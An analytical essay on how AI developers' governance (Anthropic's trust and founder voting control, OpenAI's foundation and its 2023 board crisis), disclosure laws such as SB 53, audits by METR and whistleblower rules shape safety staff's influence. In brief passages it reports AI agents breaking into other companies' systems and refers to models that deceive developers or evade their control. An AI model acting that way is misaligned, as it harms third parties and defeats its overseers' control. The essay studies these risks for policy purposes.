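Four directors can dismiss Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to do so. On paper, though, its few trustees, who have no money in the company, could remove him through the board, if necessary by replacing directors who supported him with others who didn't. The founders' 50.1% couldn't stop this, because their votes fill only the other three seats.

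Investors who think Amodei is too cautious have no such route. Anthropic warned them that its structure could obstruct an unwanted takeover or an attempt to vote directors out, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported. The hostile bidder Hart and Zingales describe, who buys a company to make it dirtier, would fail to take over Anthropic.

But the share structure doesn't prevent the other founders, who hold senior jobs, from resigning together if the trust's directors dismiss him, and their employees might follow them.

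### Who could change the trust?

When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that most changes to the trust or its powers would need the trustees' consent. As a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make changes without that consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic said it included the failsafe because the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. It didn't publish the required percentages at the time.

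Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them. Delaware's usual rules would make that difficult. The board must first propose any change to the charter, and the trust elects most of the board. A class of shares also gets its own vote on a change that would remove its special rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share. The founders and employees could avoid both requirements only if the charter itself provides an exception, like the 2023 failsafe.

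Employees' Class E shares may be part of such a route. The prospectus's cover says they vote on "certain limited matters", and Business Standard, citing a report from before the filing, described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Stokel-Walker found that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. None of these sources lists the matters or the majorities required, so Mowshowitz's claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

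If he is right, employees have more formal power than safety staff at any other leading developer, because the founders would need the employees' support to weaken the trust. But the employees could also help the founders defeat a trust that tried to stop a profitable release, and many of them would have millions of dollars at stake.

The filing also covers the possibility that someone who doesn't support the company's mission could come to hold the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Since those provisions only require balancing, a new holder could probably fill most of the board with people who gave safety very little weight.

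### OpenAI's foundation and its promises to two states

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, in which no founder has a special block of votes. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director, according to Stokel-Walker. Anthropic's trust, by comparison, can replace a little over half of Anthropic's board.

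OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, and gave them written undertakings in return. One requires its directors, on questions of safety and security, to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This goes well beyond the normal duty of a public benefit corporation. The undertakings also confirm that a committee of the foundation can halt a release.

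For the six-week delay, this would mean that OpenAI's directors had to ignore the $2 billion of lost sales, while Anthropic's directors could consider it. That is a big difference if the board treats the delay as a safety question. But nearly every launch date is also a commercial question, and the directors themselves decide which kind of question they face.

OpenAI's arrangement also has an outside enforcer, because an attorney general can investigate a charity and take it to court. Nobody has a comparable role at Anthropic. Lawyers who worked on its trust wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough, but mentioned no public official.

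The foundation's main weakness is that many of its directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept a few of the foundation's directors off the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but has no vote.

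The foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI. A 26% holding would be worth $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation the company was seeking in December. The foundation plans to spend its wealth on good causes, so its directors have the same reason to protect the company's value as employees who have pledged their shares to charity. Anthropic's trust avoids this problem because its share has no claim on profits.

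### The week OpenAI's board lost

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had more direct power than Anthropic's trust has now. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explained that the board could dismiss the chief executive on its own and that its members had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Its six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

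On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. The directors gave no example of what Altman had hidden from them, so staff and investors had to guess.

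Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The talks broke down on Sunday night, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

On Monday employees released a letter calling on the board to reinstate Altman and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join him at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Nearly all of the 770 employees eventually threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

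The crisis had put a planned sale of employees' shares at risk, though the letter didn't mention money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to lead the purchase at a valuation of about $86 billion. An employee whose stock had been worth $1 million at the old price could expect to sell it for nearly $3 million, but could be left with nothing if most of the staff left. Microsoft's chief technology officer also promised OpenAI's staff jobs that matched their pay, which made the threat to leave much easier to carry out.

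No court overturned Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft worked because Microsoft had the computers and the licence to OpenAI's technology that they needed to continue their work there, and different wording in OpenAI's charter would not have changed that.

The crisis is a much poorer test of whether a board can act on a safety concern. Stokel-Walker notes that an outside review found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not worries about AI safety, while Fortune describes safety as reportedly part of the reason. Toner's 2024 account falls somewhere between the two, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If that is true, the directors had a good reason to act even without a particular danger in mind, since they couldn't supervise safety using false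 reports.

If the directors had published that accusation on the Friday, with evidence, some employees might have taken their side. Their silence left Altman's supporters to explain what had happened. A board that plans to use its power against a chief executive probably needs a case it can explain to the staff within a day.

That weekend Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it couldn't. He had a point about the legal structure, since Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests and the trust can dismiss only directors. But Anthropic's staff have the same kind of leverage that OpenAI's had, and much more money to lose. No rival could easily hire 5,300 people over a weekend, which might help the trust.

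### Founders who outvote cautious shareholders

A founder with majority voting control can resist shareholders who put profit ahead of safety, but can also overrule shareholders who are worried about safety. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power*. A proposal he opposes would fail even if every other shareholder supported it.

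For years, activist shareholders used Meta's annual meetings to raise concerns about children's safety on its platforms, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The activists wanted more caution, and listening to them might have saved the other shareholders money. That is uncertain, because the proposals mostly asked for reports, which don't make a product safer unless managers act on them.

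Proposals about AI have fared no better. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that their AI tools would spread false information, and each proposal won less than a fifth of the votes. These totals understate the support among outside investors. At Meta, a 20% vote would mean that half of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control were in favour.

Removing the founder's votes might not change the result. Apple has no controlling shareholder, yet a union federation's 2024 proposal asking the company to be more open about its use of AI also failed, with about 37% of the vote. The comparison is rough because the two proposals asked for different things. Most such proposals are also only advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes.

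In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder who also owned stock in many other companies argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage Meta did to the rest of his portfolio. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to shareholders only as investors in that company. Diversified investors therefore can't use that duty to make directors put safety first for the sake of their other holdings. A public benefit corporation's directors could take damage to those holdings into account, but nobody could make them give it much weight.

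Anthropic's founders could vote down a request for more testing as easily as a request for less. Having seven founders gives some protection against one person's bad judgement. But they left OpenAI together, two of them are brother and sister, and they have stayed united since, so their votes are less independent than those of seven unconnected people would be.

The stock market seems unlikely to discourage founders from keeping control. Almost half of the technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause of this difference, because founders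 of the companies investors want most can demand the most control.

### Who can hold the founders and trustees to account?

Insulating managers from shareholders doesn't make them answer to the public. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020) makes this argument about companies in general. Shareholders can at least dismiss directors. If the law or a charter takes that power away without giving it to employees, customers or neighbours, managers become less accountable to everyone and may use the extra freedom to benefit themselves.

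The argument fits Anthropic fairly well, because the company's structure moves power from investors to the founders and the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their own successors. In his interview with Stokel-Walker, Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL.

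Speaking to Fortune, law professor Jesse Fried made a harsher version of the complaint, comparing OpenAI's old board with Ben & Jerry's board. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried said that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and that the company couldn't easily remove them.

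A safety advocate might reply that this is what such a board is for, since a board that can never cost its owners money can't delay a dangerous product. But an owner can get round a mission board. Unilever did so in 2022 when it sold the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections, and the ice cream stayed on sale.

Anthropic answers critics of its structure partly by appealing to its founders' character. In its filing, as The Straits Times reported, the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and admits that their decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. It also defends its provisions for changing the structure as a way to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". These disclosures give fair warning to potential investors, who can choose not to buy the shares, but they don't tell people outside the company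 what happens if the founders are wrong.

The independent evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit and the federal safety law that Amodei proposed in November would protect safety decisions better than the company's share structure, because they depend less on trusting the founders' judgement. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with Tallarita what would make a commitment to safety last when it badly hurts profit. The evidence from OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's suggests that it would need support from people the profit-seeking side can't dismiss, buy out or hire away, and a public authority comes closest to meeting that condition.

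### What the first weeks of trading show

Investors bought Anthropic's shares knowing they would have almost no control. Founders of other sought-after AI companies can now expect to raise money on similar terms, so weak voting rights need not prevent a careful developer from raising capital.

Anthropic's share price has moved too much, for too many reasons, to show what investors think of its governance structure. The shares closed at about $92 the day before the company announced its training delay, a figure calculated from their rise on the day of the announcement. That was 18% below their first trade on 19 November but still above the offer price, and even after the rise they remained below that first trade. To measure a discount for governance, an analyst would need to compare Anthropic with a company that had the same models and customers but ordinary voting shares.

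Nothing has yet tested the rules, either. A test would require a public dispute between investors and the founders or trustees, and the delay didn't cause one because the shares went up. A delay that cut revenue for several quarters while a rival pulled ahead would be a harder case. If the share price then fell, the company would have to issue more shares to pay for the same computing power. Employees will also be selling more of their shares over the coming months. If the price drops when they do, observers could easily mistake the effect of those sales for investors' reaction to the company's caution.

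## Do disclosure duties give safety staff more influence?

Disclosure duties can give safety staff more influence, but mainly where the company has published a promise specific enough that people can tell when it is broken. In mining and other industries, making safety records more visible reduced injuries and violations. AI developers can avoid this pressure more easily because they write most of the promises the law holds them to and can rewrite them later.

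### From an opinion to a rule

The testers in the earlier example want six more weeks because their filter blocks most, but not all, requests for a new kind of cyberattack. If the company has published nothing on the subject, the testers can only give managers their opinion that the filter is too weak. Managers may disagree, and the launch date is already set.

Suppose instead that the company's safety framework promises a filter that blocks 99% of such requests before release, but the filter blocks only 93%. The testers no longer have to persuade anyone that 93% is dangerous. If the company must also publish its test results, a manager who overrules the testers has to either publish evidence that the company broke its promise or hide the result, which may be illegal.

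California can also fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The fine is small, but the business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who knowingly let a company break the law. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied that principle in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a case about a coal company where a mine explosion had killed 29 people. Testers who would lose an argument about risk can therefore ask the company's lawyers whether it is breaking the law.

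People outside the company can add pressure once they know about a breach. A regulator can investigate, a bank can write the framework into its contract, and investors can sell their shares.

All of this depends on the framework's wording. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", the testers again have only their opinion to defend. Company lawyers know this, so making frameworks enforceable gives them a reason to keep the wording vague.

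### What four sets of rules require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first US state law specifically about the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

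New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose material information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, but it has no rules specific to AI.

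| Rules | What the public sees | What an authority receives | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of release | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The safety framework, and a report on each new model | Serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
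| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to reduce risk | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law | Material risks and results every quarter and year; certain major events within four business days | The same documents | No single cap; regulators can fine the company and investors can sue for their losses |

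At its October rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. A fine of that size would not by itself persuade the invented developer to accept a delay costing $2 billion. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue might, because 3% of $81 billion is $2.4 billion. But if managers saw only a one-in-ten chance of paying it, the expected cost would fall to $240 million, and releasing the model without the delay would again be cheaper.

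California's bill started out stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million and changed the bill so that assessments of models in internal use would no longer be public. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm.

That last change could matter a great deal because, under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, so this category might not cover the event that did most to make the company pause. The break-in might instead have qualified under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls.

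### Little sign of enforcement

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyberattack ability. For models at that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and the Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't applied them.

OpenAI denied breaking the law, Fortune reported. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and it believed this one couldn't. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both its promise and its classification of the model. The group couldn't sue, because SB 53 leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

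No fine under any of the three AI laws appears to have been made public by December 2026. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also worried that the law might not last, because President Trump had issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI.

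The lack of fines could mean that developers are obeying the law or that nobody is checking closely. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish summaries of the incidents without naming the companies.

### What publication did in other industries

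Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Dissemination of Non-Financial Information Through Financial Reports*, studied a US law that from 2010 required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public on a regulator's website. Citations for safety violations at these companies' mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines whose owners weren't covered by the requirement.

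Output per worker also fell, by about 0.9%, which suggests that mines changed how they worked instead of just reporting fewer injuries. Christensen and colleagues think investors' reactions explain part of the improvement. Gilje and Wittry's finding that listed companies run more dangerous mines makes this more plausible, since they attribute the danger to shareholders not knowing what managers are doing. The main doubt is that the explosion at Massey's mine happened in the same year and led to tougher inspections everywhere, and listed owners may have responded more strongly to those.

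Publicity can have larger effects when it singles out an offender. In 2009, a US workplace-safety agency began issuing press releases about large fines, usually those of at least $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but only the first would get a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared cases on either side of the cut-off to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine.

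After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. The agency would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their own workers would react, which is encouraging for AI, where researchers can easily find other jobs. But these press releases followed an inspection and a fine. California does not routinely inspect AI developers, and it keeps their incident reports confidential.

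Health care provides the main warning about disclosure, although it seemed to succeed at first. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had dropped by 41% in three years.

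Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that surgeons were avoiding the sickest patients, whose deaths could hurt their scores more than the adjustment allowed for. They tested this by following elderly heart attack patients, including those who didn't have surgery, because surgeons couldn't choose who was in that group.

The patients who had bypass surgery in the two states became roughly 4% to 5% healthier relative to those in other states, judged by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before surgery. Surgeons did more operations, costs went up and the sickest patients did worse. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

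An AI developer can use the same trick more easily because it chooses many of its own tests. It can skip a test it expects to go badly, or train the model on problems similar to those in published tests. It can also keep a worrying model for internal use, where the public learns less about it. Mine injury figures are much harder to manipulate because a mine owner can't choose which accidents count.

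### A promise the company can rewrite

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, a safety framework in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, TIME reported, Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

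Anthropic argued in the policy that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become more dangerous. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop alone. Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at later stages.

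Another argument for softer promises is that strict ones may put more pressure on testers. If a test result automatically stops training, everyone with a launch date to meet has a reason to dispute it.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of dated goals. One goal was to build an internal system to find ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this in October, almost three months early, and keeps the original wording so readers can see what was promised. Safety staff can use a dated goal to ask for engineers and computing power, but it doesn't help them much if they want to stop a launch.

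Critics reply that a promise to pause is worth something only if it still holds when rivals keep going. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement, *MisAnthropic*. Mint reported that the statement accused the company of winning trust through its reputation for safety while retreating from earlier commitments, and of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York that it claimed to support. Oliver Hart, whose theory of amoral drift predicts roughly this kind of retreat, signed the statement.

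Chris Painter of METR made a narrower objection when the policy changed, telling TIME that without clear lines the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. This criticism seems more useful for safety staff because, even if Anthropic was right that pausing alone would achieve little, the old pledge gave testers a specific point when managers had to stop and explain themselves.

SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change. According to PolicyRisk, a developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a reason within 30 days. In principle, managers who didn't want to wait six weeks for a better filter could lower the 99% standard one day, release the model the next and publish their reason weeks later. A law could prevent this by requiring a delay of, say, 90 days before any weaker commitment took effect.

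Anthropic's pledge was probably never enforceable under SB 53. In December 2025 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Other developers can also keep their most ambitious promises in a document that the state doesn't enforce.

### Who decides that a line was crossed?

Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it when AI's help has doubled the pace of progress, and Anthropic itself decides whether that has happened.

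In August Anthropic published a risk report that put the speed-up from AI at less than double. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under double in the unredacted version and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private figures.

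The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close Anthropic was to its threshold. METR's researchers agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. They also thought the company might already have crossed its threshold by then, though most thought it probably had not. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a difference in emphasis like this would be very hard to punish.

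The next disclosure came in a document required by securities law, the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of it. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a big acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

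The change from "might" to "already has" probably has a legal explanation. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, didn't update the risks it listed for investors. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors, and Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million. A company about to sell shares to the public has a strong reason to avoid the same mistake.

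Securities law therefore seems to have produced a clearer admission than Anthropic's own policy had, though METR's findings, published five days before Anthropic announced its decision, may also have played a part. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR had concluded from the findings and the policy that Anthropic was already over the line.

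The duty has limits as a safety tool. It is strongest when a company sells new shares, and OpenAI, which hasn't listed, publishes no such filings. Readers can also miss important facts among routine warnings. Jay Ritter, the finance professor cited earlier, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

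Meeting the threshold also didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models. The policy recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Staff who want those measures can quote the company's recommendation, but managers can reply that it depends on other companies acting too.

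### Writing less down

Anything staff put in writing can later reach a regulator or a court. When Google found the Google+ bug, its legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure could prompt regulatory scrutiny. That memo became central to the investors' case. A company lawyer might reasonably conclude that staff should raise such concerns by phone in future, so that there is no written record.

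Google had already done much to limit what its internal records could reveal. In the US government's case against its search monopoly, the court heard that the company deleted many internal chat messages after 24 hours by default and trained employees to avoid words that might look bad in a lawsuit. Judge Amit Mehta criticised these habits in his 2024 ruling. Google adopted them because it feared lawsuits, not because it had a duty to disclose, but a duty to report dangers creates the same fear.

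Training people to raise safety concerns only in meetings could hurt safety staff more than anyone. A tester who writes "the filter isn't ready" creates a dated record that managers can't later deny receiving. Without that record, the tester can't prove they raised the concern, and colleagues in other teams won't learn from the problem.

SB 53 guards against this to some extent. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Confidential reports to the state should also encourage frankness, but investors and customers never see them, and in the mining study their reactions seem to have mattered.

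### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An outsider needs to compare what the company publishes with what its staff know. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

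METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models, which no outsider could have worked out from public launches. Their estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled rested partly on a broad set of benchmarks, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure is very uncertain, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The researchers guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

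Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. METR could tell readers this and still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal.

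Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the scaling policy, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons may well be true, but the company was also two weeks from its stock-market listing, and nobody outside could judge whether a given cut protected the public or the business.

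Earlier reviews had gone more smoothly. In 2025 METR found the cuts to another Anthropic risk report justified on balance. In a pilot study early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses no removal of important evidence beyond what the text notes. Conflict over secrecy seems to grow as the subject gets closer to what makes a company competitive.

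METR has criticized Anthropic despite their good relations. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk. Any safety staff who had privately made the same criticism would have had an independent report to cite.

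In October Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers the same access as employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quoted Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six evaluators is about one for every 880 employees. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that governments place inside banks, but Krell pointed out that big banks get whole teams. Bank examiners also have a regulator's legal powers behind them, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave.

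Governments have mostly left such checks voluntary. California's SB 53 left out the section on outside audits that was in its unsuccessful predecessor, SB 1047. At the end of September, AI executives met Trump in Washington to endorse self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The Associated Press reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord there that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could ignore its auditor's findings without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise to the president.

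Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. California may follow, since in November it recommended new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

A legal duty to hire an auditor can still fail if the company chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, auditors kept reporting pollution just below the legal limit, although it was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

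An AI auditor has a harder job, because no instrument measures whether a filter is good enough. The auditor can still check whether the testers asked for six more weeks, what managers answered and whether the published report matches the test results. Much of that information will come from talking to the testers, who will speak freely only if they can't lose their jobs or shares for it.

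## What legal protection does an employee who reports a danger have?

In the United States, employees usually have some protection from dismissal if they report that an AI company is breaking the law, but often have none if they report something dangerous that is legal. Most whistleblower laws cover conduct that a statute already forbids, such as fraud, and no federal statute forbids a developer from releasing a model whose filter is too weak.

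Some older industries don't have this gap. San Francisco Public Press compared the rules and found that workers in aviation, railways and car manufacturing, including contractors, are protected when they report any safety hazard, even if it breaks no law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused and put nearly $2 million at risk.

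The news site Vox exposed the terms on 17 May, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, and that the company had never used it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, some of them signed by Altman. Within a week OpenAI dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from that promise, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return.

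In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use to them because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- A company would not ban criticism about risks, or take away vested money because of it.
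- It would give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It would let them raise concerns with the public too, provided they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, because an employee would be the first to judge whether the other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, as described in the second principle, staff should raise concerns through it first.

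OpenAI's changes mostly met the first principle. The company also set up an anonymous hotline and published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, which partly met the second. It made no promise like the fourth. These changes were voluntary, and a company can reverse a policy more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

### What California's law gives safety staff

The California Legislature made some of these protections binding in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. The law gives the strongest rights to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control and harm caused with a stolen model.

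A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but doesn't have to be right, and the harm needn't have happened yet.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It isn't enough that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of three things:

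- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside this list, however large. That matters for the testers who want six more weeks, because their filter is meant to stop people from using the model in attacks. If the company promised a filter that blocks 99% of requests, the testers can report a broken promise. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", they probably can't rely on the catastrophic-risk clause, even if they expect an attack to cost $10 billion.

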